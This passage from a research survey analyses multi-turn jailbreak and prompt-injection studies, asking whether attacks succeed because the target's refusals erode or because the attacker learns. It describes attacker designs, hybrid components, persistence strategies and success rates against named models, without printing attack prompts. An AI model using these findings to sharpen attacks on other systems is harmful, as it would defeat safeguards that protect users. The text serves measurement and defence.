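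Reading the replies can also help the attacker keep the conversation coherent, even if the attacker learns nothing about refusals from them. A message planned in advance may not fit what the target model has just written.

The order of the tests also matters, because Zhang and colleagues kept the best part at each stage before testing the next. The revision rules and controllers therefore had to improve on an attack that already had the strongest writer. A writer designed for one attack may also do badly with another attack's controller. Zhang and colleagues present the procedure as a controlled test of individual parts and didn't try every combination.

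In a later experiment on 21 target models, with a controlled budget and a single judge, Zhang and colleagues combined the writer from one of the two strongest attacks with the revision rule and controller from the other. The hybrid succeeded on 71% of goals on average, compared with 55% for the attack that supplied the writer and 51% for the attack that supplied the revision rule and controller. By this rough comparison, replacing the writer added about 20 percentage points, and replacing the revision rule and controller together added about 16.

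On these numbers, the writer matters slightly more. The 16 points may combine the effects of selection and learning, since the controller decides which attempts to keep and the revision rule changes the messages. The hybrid did better than the writer's original attack against most targets, but slightly worse on both Claude models in the test.

### Repeating one strategy

Some attacks begin with a list of different strategies, on the assumption that variety helps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running two attacks up to 15 times on each goal. XTeaming's writer used a new strategy from a prepared list in each run. Crescendo's writer kept the same strategy but chose words fairly randomly, so that the conversations differed. Both attacks used the same revision rule and controller. Goals dropped out once an attack succeeded on them.

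The single strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The list's success rate rose more gradually and ended at about the same level. For some goals, neither attack succeeded in any of its 15 runs.

The prepared list added little variety. Zhang and colleagues scored how similar the messages from different runs were, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. Against GPT-4o, the first messages scored 0.77 with the list and 0.81 with the single strategy. Averaged over all turns, the scores were 0.81 and 0.82. Conversations that started differently became more alike as they went on, perhaps because the attacker was pursuing the same harmful goal in all of them.

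Each run was a complete new attack, so the rise over 15 runs doesn't require the target model or the attacker to change between runs. We would expect this pattern from resampling whole conversations, with the curve levelling off as fewer easy goals remain.

But this doesn't show that feedback is useless, because the writer still read the replies within each run. The experiment compared two ways of varying the conversations, and chance variation did as well as deliberate planning. Even that conclusion needs some care because the writers also differed, and a weaker writer with a good list of strategies could match a stronger writer without one.

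### What remembering failures adds

Beyer and colleagues' results show little sign of learning in attacks that rewrite a single message. Conversations may give an attacker more to learn from, because each refusal comes at a particular point and often includes a reason.

Varying only what the attacker remembers is a cleaner test than swapping one writer for another. If the failed exchanges are removed from the target model's context in every condition, a difference between conditions can't come from the target having seen them. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind and found success rates of 48.3% when the attacker remembered why its attempts had been rejected and 36.1% when it didn't. These figures are averages over two benchmarks, with one older target model tested on each. One of the benchmarks was so small (apparently 15 goals)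 that chance could account for part of the gap.

### How developers report repeated attempts

AI companies now publish attack success rates by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in something an agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. This differs from a user getting a model to comply with a harmful request, but the figures are useful here because they cover up to 200 attempts.

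Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the July model Claude Opus 5, includes a test with fixed attacks. The test draws on 1,130 attacks from a competition with 28 scenarios. These attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. They were complete before the test began, so they can't reflect anything learned from Opus 5's replies.

For coding tasks, Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker improves through search and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and it made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. A similar test covered 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

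Comparable figures exist for two earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 in graphical interfaces, taken from Anthropic's February 2026 safety report.

The last column of the table applies the formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, as if every scenario had the same chance of success. The per-attempt rates come from a single attempt, except in the adaptive tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, where they are averages over all attempts.

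| Target model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | At least one success | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, fixed attacks | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
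| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, adaptive, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 57.5% | almost 100% |
| Opus 5, adaptive, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, adaptive, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |

The tests differ too much for a comparison between all the models. Within each row, though, the cumulative rate is lower than it would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. Differences in difficulty between scenarios are therefore enough to explain large increases, such as the one from 4.7% to 63%, without learning or erosion. Opus 5's results with the graphical interface are an extreme case, since all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios.

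The adaptive attacker may still have learned something. Differences between scenarios pull the cumulative rate down and could hide a rise in the chance of success from early to late attempts. To check, we'd need to see how the success rate changed within each scenario over the 200 attempts.

In the coding test, the attacker did much of its learning before it faced Opus 5. Anthropic explains that the attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models before turning to the newest ones. The test therefore shows how well lessons from older models carry over, and a new model could do well partly because the attacker is used to its predecessors. But the attacker also benefited from practicing on the exact scenarios used in the test. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't do this, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

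It also matters whether each attempt starts a new session. If it does, a success rate that rises with the number of attempts can't come from erosion within one conversation, because the earlier failures aren't in the target model's context. Anthropic's description of these tests doesn't specify this. The set-up suggests new sessions, since the agent comes across the attack during a task, and each new attempt would normally mean running the task again.

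Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card covers. But when the user made the malicious request, Opus 5.5 refused less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated. A model that resists hidden instructions therefore won't necessarily refuse malicious users reliably.

### Attackers who can go back

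Anthropic's test of Opus 5's safeguards against cyberattacks comes closer to the full loop of attacking, getting feedback and trying again. Another language model, without the usual safety training, stands in for a human tester and may call Opus 5 up to 400 times per task. It learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier state and try something else. An automatic check confirms whether the attack achieved its goal, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the wording. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low and similar to that of its earlier Fable models.

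This is a realistic test of the whole system, but it combines every source of success. Some calls continue a conversation, and others return to an earlier point. The attacker can select, learn and try again, so it would be hard to tell which of these caused a high success rate.

Companies tend to report how long human testers worked. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, with an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another outside firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also failed, with 150 attempts per task. Unlike a count of attempts, hours include the time people spend studying their failures and planning, but a total doesn't separate time spent learning from time spent trying again.

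In Anthropic's longer conversations about harmful topics, the user also reacts to the model's replies. Another Claude model plays this user, following a written description of the person's aims and tactics. Opus 5, tested without the extra instructions it gets in Anthropic's own app, behaved appropriately from start to finish in 91% of 120 conversations about election abuses. When given single harmful requests about elections, it gave a harmless answer all 300 times.

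The gap could arise even if pressure had no effect, because the conversation figure is cumulative and one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. With a constant 1% chance of a bad reply at each turn, about 10% of ten-turn conversations would fail, while 300 single requests at the same rate would still all get harmless answers about 5% of the time. The requests and the scoring also differed between the two tests. Within these conversations, the user's messages and the model's context both change at every turn.

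## What can be read from a rising curve when both sides change?

When an attacker reacts to each reply within one conversation, the target model's context and the attacker's knowledge grow together. Salmani and Lewis ask whether their share of safe replies fell because the target became less reliable or because the attacker became more effective. They offer an answer based on how the attacker's messages changed during the conversation.

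### A user made from the same model

Salmani and Lewis tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. In each test, a second copy of the target model played a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal, so neither side was more capable than the other. The goal was to get either medical advice that only a professional should give or information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

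The short conversations formed trees. The target wrote two replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis call this depth 11 because they count messages from both sides. Each tree had 2,048 sixth replies, and the researchers grew ten trees for every model and goal. A full tree to the fifty-first reply, or depth 101, would be too large to generate, so they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and goal. The table gives the share of safe replies.

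| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. For GPT-OSS-20B and the medical goal, the safe share fell by 44 percentage points over the first five follow-ups and by 18 over the next 45.

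The figures in the first column, for the short conversations, are uncertain because each rests on only 20 first replies, two per tree. A model that failed one time in twenty would still produce 20 safe replies 36% of the time. The 2,048 sixth replies in each tree are also far from independent, since they all descend from the same two first replies. But the drop is large and appears in all six rows, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

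### Do safer messages rule out a better attacker?

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the user's messages. They argue that if each reply depended only on the preceding message, replies should become safer when the messages do. The messages did become safer, and from roughly the fifteenth to twentieth reply onwards, about half or more of them counted as safe for much of the remaining conversation. Yet the replies kept getting less safe, so something other than the latest message must affect them, and the earlier conversation is the obvious candidate.

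In one passage, Salmani and Lewis go further and say this suggests that increasingly "unsafe or effective" messages did not cause the decline. The evidence supports this only for "unsafe". Llama Guard measures how harmful a message looks, and an attacker who learns from refusals would presumably learn to write messages that look harmless. We would therefore also expect successful adaptation to produce safer-looking messages followed by less safe replies. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge elsewhere that the labels don't measure effectiveness and that a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

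Some late messages may also look harmless because they depend on earlier ones. A request for more detail, for example, contains nothing dangerous by itself. If the model answers with dangerous detail, the history mattered, but only because the message has no meaning without it. We can't tell from this whether the model had become more willing to grant the same request.

The user may also have stopped attacking at times, because it was itself a safety-trained model and such models are unreliable attackers. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write hostile follow-ups to 466 medical questions. It refused to write 8% of the second-turn messages, 32% of the third and 54% of the fourth, and the software passed its refusals to the target as if they were user messages. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that even an attacker trained not to refuse could drift from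 its goal as a conversation went on.

Abandoned attacks can't explain all of Salmani and Lewis's data, though. If half of the messages are safe but only a quarter of the replies are, at least a quarter of all exchanges pair a safe message with an unsafe reply.

Salmani and Lewis let every conversation continue after its first unsafe reply. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that a model that has answered one harmful question may go on answering follow-ups. Salmani and Lewis's figures for later turns therefore include both new failures and continuations of earlier ones.

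This could produce nearly the whole curve. Take a model that gives an unsafe reply 15% of the time at the start or after a safe reply, and 95% of the time after an unsafe one. If $u_t$ is the share of unsafe replies at turn $t$, then

$$u_{t+1} = 0.15(1-u_t) + 0.95u_t$$

With a starting failure rate of 15%, the share of safe replies falls from 85% at the first turn to 45% at the sixth and 25% at the fifty-first, all within the ranges that Salmani and Lewis found. But the hazard stays at 15%, so a model that hasn't yet failed is no more likely to fail on the next turn, however long it has been pressed. A single lapse, which may be due to chance, is enough to change the replies that come after it.

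That is still erosion, because an earlier unsafe reply in the context makes the next one more likely. But this model differs from one whose refusals weaken under repeated pressure, and it needs a different remedy. Removing the unsafe reply from the context might restore the first model's refusals, but it would leave all the pressure in the second model's context.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have separated these causes. They mention two possible mechanisms, uneven attention to long inputs and a tendency to go along with the user's position, but don't test either. Their study covers only two harmful goals, and they don't estimate how common the decline is. They suggest using human attackers in future work, but people also learn from replies, so this alone wouldn't separate the causes.

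### One attacker, two targets

Comparing targets under the same attacker gives some further information. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-ups in Sheoran and Hao's test, the share of unsafe replies rose from 35% at the first turn to 79% at the fourth for GPT-4.1-mini, but fell from 32% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An attacker that simply got better with practice should have done better against both targets, so the targets must have responded differently to the pressure. Claude explicitly described the user's messages as manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies, so it may have used the history as a warning.

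But the two targets received different messages, because the attacker read each target's replies before writing its next message. A partial answer from GPT-4.1-mini would have given it more to build on than a firm refusal from Claude. The failure rate also depended on which model was attacking. At the second turn, Claude gave unsafe replies 28% of the time when GPT-4o-mini was attacking and 49% when another copy of Claude was, even though 8% of the attacking Claude's messages were refusals.

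In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) report that the attack success rate rose from 35% with one turn to 86% with up to five. They attribute the rise to both the attacker's refinements and eroding defenses, but don't separate the two. Repeated tries alone could produce a similar rise, since five independent tries at 35% would reach 88% if all goals were equally hard.

### Measuring the time to the first failure

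Survival analysis follows each conversation only until its first failure, so it doesn't mix new failures with continuing ones. The survival function $S(t)$ is the share of conversations with no failure up to and including turn $t$.

The usual way to include censored conversations, which end before any failure, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{k \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

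where $n_k$ is the number of conversations still running and safe just before turn $k$, and $d_k$ is the number that fail at that turn. Say 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn, a technical fault then ends another 40, and 10 of the remaining 50 fail at the second turn. The estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the interrupted conversations as safe would give 80%, and leaving them out would give 67%.

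The estimate assumes that conversations cut short were as risky as those that continued. That could be wrong if the attacking model causes the interruption. Owiredu-Ashley's rules end a conversation after the attacker refuses twice in a row, and an attacker may be most likely to refuse when the goal is most harmful.

To study what changes the hazard, researchers can use a regression. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its task, within a limit of 20 steps:

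$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta X_i$$

Here $X_i$ describes the agent and the experimental condition, $\beta$ measures their effects, and $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for every step. In an attack study, the $\alpha_t$ values would show whether the risk of a first failure rises from turn to turn. But the context and the attacker's knowledge both grow with $t$, so $\alpha_t$ would combine their effects. A more flexible regression can't separate these effects if the context and the attacker's knowledge always change together in the data.

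As the second section showed, the risk of a first failure can fall simply because the requests that fail easily drop out. This can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A fails 30% of the time on half of the requests and 1% of the time on the other half, while model B is twice as likely as A to fail on every request.

| Turn | Hazard for A | Hazard for B | B's hazard divided by A's |
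|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 31.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 13.0% | 18.8% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 10.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 0.7 |

By the fourth turn, B appears about a third safer than A, although it remains twice as likely to fail on any given request. This is because B has already failed on most of the easy requests, so nearly all of its remaining conversations concern hard ones. The problem is well known in medical statistics. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that a hazard ratio can change over time solely because the analysis is restricted to survivors, even in a randomized trial. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* adds that the ratio for a whole group can lie outside the range of the ratios for its subgroups.

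One partial remedy is a Cox model stratified by request, which gives each request $i$ its own baseline hazard $h_i^0(t)$:

$$h_i(t \mid x) = h_i^0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

If $x$ is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, then $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio of B to A. The method estimates $\beta$ by comparing each run that fails, at the time it fails, with the other runs on the same request. The baseline cancels out of this comparison, so an easy request no longer distorts the result for a hard one. But the fitted ratio doesn't explain why the risk rises over a conversation, because any rise that both models share is part of the baseline, which the method leaves unspecified.

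### A worked case with successive strategies

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these tools to agents. Its testing system, STING, uses 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, each worded in four ways. For each wording, STING tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each and stops when one completes the task. The paper measures time in strategies rather than turns, so if the third strategy succeeds, the target is counted as failing at time 3.

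A planning model writes the strategies before the target has replied to anything, so it can't learn from earlier failures. Each strategy starts a new conversation, which keeps those failures out of the target's context. A higher success rate after ten strategies than after one must therefore come from having more attempts and more varied plans. The curve resembles the resampling curves in the second section, except that the messages differ between attempts.

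Both sides also change within each strategy. The attacking model reads every reply and gets feedback on refusals and unfinished steps, while the target's context grows. A curve over strategies shows only whether each strategy worked as a whole, so it can't show which of these changes helped the attack.

The curves can be used to compare targets. With English attacks, STING eventually succeeded on 85% of task versions against Qwen3-Next, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash and 44% against GPT-5.1. Talokar and colleagues summarize each curve by adding up the success rates after one strategy, after two, and so on. If a target fails on 60% of tasks at the first strategy and on no more after that, the total over ten strategies is 6. If all of those failures come at the tenth strategy, the total is 0.6, although the attack success rate after ten strategies is 60% in both cases.

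The stratified Cox model also worked well for comparing languages. The researchers used the same English plans for attacks in seven languages, then compared results within each harmful task. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard per strategy was between 1.18 and 2.08 times as high in Urdu as in English, with 95% confidence. For Qwen3-Next, it was 0.44 to 0.74 times as high in Telugu as in English. Thirteen of the 18 comparisons with English showed no clear difference. These results are fairly easy to interpret because the researchers set the language before the attack began. They can't set how much the attacker has learned by turn six in the same way while the attack runs freely.

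Talokar and colleagues also found that STING got agents to complete much more of the harmful tasks than a single request did. For Qwen3-Next, the average score rose from 35% to 73%. But the single request was one attempt, while STING could use up to 100 exchanges and kept the best score for each task, so some of the gain would have appeared even if the agent's safety hadn't worn down and the attacker hadn't learned.

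A further test of STING gives a hint about learning. It replaced parts of STING with weaker models in attacks on Qwen3-Next that used up to five strategies. Weakening both the attacking model and the models that gave it feedback left the average score at 70%. Weakening the planner as well lowered it to 59%. The quality of the plans, all written before the first reply, seems to have mattered more than how skilfully the attacker reacted. The weaker attacker still read the replies, so the test doesn't show how STING would do without feedback.

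### Can accumulated change protect a model?

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li and colleagues used survival analysis on 36,951 turns of conversation in which the user couldn't learn. They asked nine models questions from a set of 700 on 39 subjects, then challenged the correct answers with up to eight follow-ups from fixed templates. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure, not a harmful reply.

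Li and colleagues wanted to know whether changes in what the user says make failure more likely. They converted each user message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If $e_t$ is the embedding of message $t$, the change from the previous message and the accumulated change are

$$D_t = 1-\cos(e_{t-1},e_t), \qquad C_t = D_2+D_3+\dots+D_t$$

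Abrupt change was associated with a much higher hazard of failure (a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o), while accumulated change was associated with a lower one. A second regression modeled the time to failure directly and found that conversations with more accumulated change lasted 1.4 to 2.6 times as long before failure. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to a gradually changing conversation, and that the second regression makes it unlikely that the result is a statistical artifact.

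The first result may reflect the templates more than changes of topic. All the follow-ups disputed the same answer, but some only asked whether the model was sure, while others claimed expertise or proposed a particular wrong answer. A large $D_t$ therefore often means that the kind of challenge has changed, and some kinds may be more persuasive than others.

An even simpler explanation for the apparent protection is that $C_t$ can only grow as a conversation continues. If every message differed from the last by 0.5, a conversation that failed at the second turn would have a total of 0.5, and one that survived all eight turns would have 3.5. The longer conversation would have the larger total even if change had no effect on the model. The second regression uses summary figures for each whole conversation, so it is directly exposed to this problem and can't be used to check for it.

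Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* gives the example of comparing cancer patients who received a treatment with those who didn't, counting survival from diagnosis. Patients must live long enough to start the treatment, and those who die while waiting count as untreated. The treatment then appears to prolong life even if it does nothing. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* traces the bias to a mismatch in timing, such as defining a patient's exposure using information from after the start of the study.

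The Cox regression by Li and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because it compares conversations at the same turn and uses only the change so far. But comparing survivors can still mislead. For example, half of a model's answers might be fragile and half firm. Fragile answers give way 60% of the time after a big change and 20% after a small one, while firm answers give way 5% of the time after either. Fragile answers then make up 30% of the conversations that survive a big change and 46% of those that survive a small one. If a small change comes next, the hazard is 9.4% after an earlier big change and 11.9% after an earlier small one. The earlier big change seems to protect the model, but the hazard is lower only because more of the fragile answers have already given way.

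Li and colleagues also report, however, that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for those they classed as low-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradual change makes a model more resistant.

### When the test stops at the first success

Many attack programs stop as soon as they succeed, which makes a conversation's length depend on its outcome. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, encountered this problem when they tried to predict from the course of a conversation whether an attack would work. They generated 7,525 conversations with four target models, using a single type of attack and a limit of eight turns. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack lasted all eight turns.

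Given one successful and one failed attack, Ozmen and Majumdar's first classifiers ranked the successful one higher 99% of the time. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because other measures, such as the total distance travelled between embeddings, also grew with length. They then used only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least that long. The figure fell to between 65% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

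Any running total would have had the same flaw. The program stopped counting at the first success, so failed attacks would contain more refusals, more text and more changes of approach simply because they went on longer. A researcher might mistake this for evidence that persistence backfires.

The average of 3.3 turns is weak evidence that this type of attack works early or not at all, because the eight-turn limit accounts for most of the apparent speed. With a constant hazard that produced the same overall success rate within eight turns, successful attacks would take 3.7 turns on average.

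The hazard seems to have fallen. About 61% of the attacks succeeded within the first five turns, an average hazard of 17% per turn. Of those that reached the sixth turn, 21.9% later succeeded, or about 8% per turn. But the success rate ranged from 48% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B, so conversations with the more resistant model were overrepresented in the late turns. The records also leave out up to two refused exchanges per conversation, which the attacker deleted before trying again. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the targets became more resistant or that the attacker stopped learning.

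*The hazard of using the Poisson model* lists landmark analysis as one remedy for immortal-time bias. Researchers pick a point in time, keep only the cases that have survived to it, and predict later outcomes using only information from before it. Ozmen and Majumdar came close to this when they used only the first five turns of conversations that reached a sixth. Their simpler classifier still ranked 67% of pairs correctly, and 61% with only the first two turns.

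They suggest that the remaining signal partly reflects the target gradually resisting less. It could also reflect differences between targets or goals. Some targets were much easier to attack than others, so a classifier that only recognized a target's writing style would do better than chance.

Salmani and Lewis continued each conversation after the first success, so all their conversations have the same length. Their records could also show how much of the decline comes from continuing failures, if they reported the hazard of a first lapse separately from the rate of unsafe replies after one. Each of their curves covers a single request, so easy requests dropping out couldn't distort the hazard, although conversations could still differ in risk after their first replies. A rising hazard would be better evidence than the present curves that pressing has an effect before the first lapse,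 but it wouldn't show whether the target had weakened or the user had found a better way to ask.

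## Which experiments can tell erosion from adaptation?

An experimenter can separate the effects of the target's context and the attacker's learning by changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Crossing context with learning

The simplest complete design has four conditions. The target model either keeps the whole conversation in its context or starts each attempt with an empty context. The attacker either follows a list of messages it wrote beforehand or reads each reply before writing the next message. All four conditions use the same harmful goals, number of attempts and judge.

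Each message has to state the request in full, and every run has to continue to the last attempt, even after a success.

The table gives invented success rates after ten attempts at each goal.

| Target's context | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied before each attempt | 10% | 30% |
| Kept | 25% | 60% |

Without either cause, the attacker still succeeds on 10% of goals, through chance and the variety of its messages. Context and learning together add 50 percentage points.

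If we add context first, the rate rises from 10% to 25%, so we attribute 15 points to erosion and the remaining 35 to adaptation. If we add learning first, the rate rises from 10% to 30%, so we attribute 20 points to adaptation and the remaining 30 to erosion. The difference between these splits comes only from the order in which we add context and learning.

The answers differ because each cause makes the other more effective. If their separate effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 10 + 15 + 20 = 45%. Statisticians call the remaining 15 points the interaction:

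$$60 - 25 - 30 + 10 = 15$$

These points appear only when both causes are present, so they don't belong to either one alone. A common convention is to average over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives erosion 22.5 points and adaptation 27.5. The shares add up to 50 only because the convention gives each cause half of the interaction.

The four rates are more useful than the averages to a developer choosing a defense. Emptying the context would cut the learning attacker's success rate from 60% to 30%, and removing its feedback would cut it from 60% to 25%. These reductions add up to 65 percentage points, but using both defenses would cut the rate by only 50, because either defense alone eliminates the interaction and the sum counts it twice.

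The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Context triples the fixed attacker's odds (from 1:9 to 1:3), and learning multiplies them by about 3.9. Multiplying the two effects predicts a rate of 56% with both causes, close to the 60% in the table. Researchers should therefore report all four rates, because the interaction nearly vanishes on the odds scale and looks large on the other.

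### The cells that researchers have filled

Sheoran and Hao ran most of the experiments in the bottom row. They tested GPT-4.1-mini against the free attacker described earlier, a fixed script, and an attacker that followed the script's order of tactics but reworded each message after reading the reply. In all three conditions, about 35% of replies were unsafe at the start. By the fourth turn, the share was 58.6% with the fixed script, 59.7% with the reworded script and 78.8% with the free attacker.

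Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right tactic matters far more than refining the wording. But the free attacker also had different instructions and more tactics to choose from, so its messages might have worked better even without feedback. At the second turn, 77.7% of replies to the free attacker were already unsafe, compared with 50.9% for the fixed script. The choice of tactics probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because about half of the free attacker's messages at that turn were generic restatements of the request.

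There was no condition with an emptied context, so we can't tell how much of the script's 24-point rise came from the context and how much from stronger messages. Novikova and colleagues varied the attacker's memory and the target's context separately, but they tested only three of the four combinations. They didn't test an attacker that forgets its failed attempts against a target that still has them in context.

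### The attacker also writes the context

Even a complete crossed experiment does not fully separate erosion from adaptation, because part of what the attacker learned affects the target through the context. The context is kept in both entries in the bottom row of the invented table, but it differs between them. The fixed attacker's history consists of messages from its list and the replies to them, while the learning attacker's history contains messages that it shaped in response to the target, perhaps to make the final request seem more acceptable.

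Statisticians call this mediation. Let $Y(q,H)$ be the chance of an unsafe reply to message $q$ after history $H$, and let the subscripts $F$ and $L$ stand for the fixed and the learning attacker. The difference between them at a given turn splits into two parts:

$$Y(q_L,H_L)-Y(q_F,H_F)=\big[Y(q_L,H_L)-Y(q_F,H_L)\big]+\big[Y(q_F,H_L)-Y(q_F,H_F)\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of the better message, and the right bracket is the effect of the history that the learning attacker built. To calculate them, researchers need $Y(q_F,H_L)$, the rate for the fixed attacker's message after the learning attacker's history. This combination never occurs in an ordinary attack, but researchers can create it by adding the fixed attacker's message to the learning attacker's conversation.

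Suppose the tenth message succeeds 30% of the time for the learning attacker and 10% for the fixed attacker, each after its own history. If the fixed attacker's tenth message succeeds 18% of the time after the learning attacker's history, then 12 points of the 20-point gap come from the message and 8 come from the history. Putting the learning attacker's message after the fixed attacker's history could give a different split, for the same reason as in the crossed table.

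The 8 points are erosion by the first section's definition, although they wouldn't exist if the attacker hadn't learned. Clearing the context at that point would remove them.

The learning attacker also learns different things in the two rows. It can only discover messages that work on their own if the target forgets every exchange, but it can also discover ways of using the conversation if the target remembers. The 30% and 60% in the invented table therefore come from attackers that started identical but may have ended up with different skills.

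### Replaying the attacker's messages

Replaying recorded messages keeps what the attacker had learned but stops it from reacting. Researchers can study different questions depending on whether they let the target write new replies or put the recorded ones back into its context.

When researchers replay the attacker's messages and the target writes new replies, the target might refuse a message that it answered in the original, and the attacker can't adjust. If the attack still works as often, it didn't depend on the attacker reacting to the target. If researchers instead keep the recorded replies and generate only the last one, they can sample it many times to measure the chance of failure after that exact history.

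In an invented case, the last message of a successful attack works 10% of the time when sent alone, 30% when the attacker's earlier messages are replayed and the target writes new replies, and 70% after the recorded conversation. The recorded history adds 60 points, but 40 of them depend on what the target happened to say the first time. It may have given a partial answer that it seldom gives. An attacker that keeps trying until it gets such an answer is exploiting chance variation in the target's replies, and the answer then stays in the context.

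Replays are also useful for comparing targets. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, sends the same recorded attacker messages to each new agent in a fresh session, so a better attacker can't explain differences between the agents. But the attacker wrote each message after reading a summary of the previous turn with another agent. A new agent may do well only because the messages answer objections it never raised. According to the benchmark's description, a replay doesn't estimate how vulnerable an agent would be to an attacker adapting to it.

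*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions that resemble steps towards a full attack. A model defending against fraud saw either the last message of a scam alone, the whole recorded scam, or messages that the attacker rewrote in response to the defender's previous action. The defender's score was the share of scams it had refused by each round, averaged over the rounds. The basic defender scored 0.775 on the last message alone and 0.847 on the whole recorded scam.

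This result may not mean that the history made the model more careful, because the replay gave the defender several messages to refuse and one refusal counted for every later round. The accumulation that inflates attack success rates therefore worked in the defender's favor. The adaptive condition also gave the attacker little to learn from. The conversation ended as soon as the defender refused or complied, so the attacker could react only when the defender asked for clarification.

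Researchers can also remove only the target's replies and leave the attacker's messages in place. If the unsafe rate then falls, the target's earlier replies were contributing to its failures. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports similar tests on ordinary conversations, where replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left answer quality unchanged. Keeping the full replies sometimes spread errors and habits of style from one turn to the next. Only 36.4% of the user messages were self-contained, so researchers will often have to rewrite a late message before sending it on its own.

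### A test question that the attacker never sees

A history can make one request more acceptable without affecting others. Researchers can test for this by ending the same history with a request for a different harmful goal. If compliance rises as much for the new request as for the original, the target has become more compliant in general. If it rises only for the original, the history probably made that request seem justified or led up to it.

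Experimenters can check for this during an attack by using a side branch. At a chosen turn, they copy the conversation, ask the target a fixed test question in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The attack continues from the original. The attacker never sees the answer, so it can't learn from it, and the test question doesn't enter the target's context in the original conversation.

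For a fixed test question $q^*$, the history $H_t$ up to turn $t$, and neutral filler $F_t$ with the same length and number of turns, the effect of the history's content is

$$E_t = \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid q^*, H_t) - \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid q^*, F_t)$$

The question never changes, so better wording can't explain a rise in $E_t$. But the attacker wrote the history, so $E_t$ still includes the effect of whatever it learned to put there. Running side branches in the fixed attacker's conversations as well would show how large that effect is.

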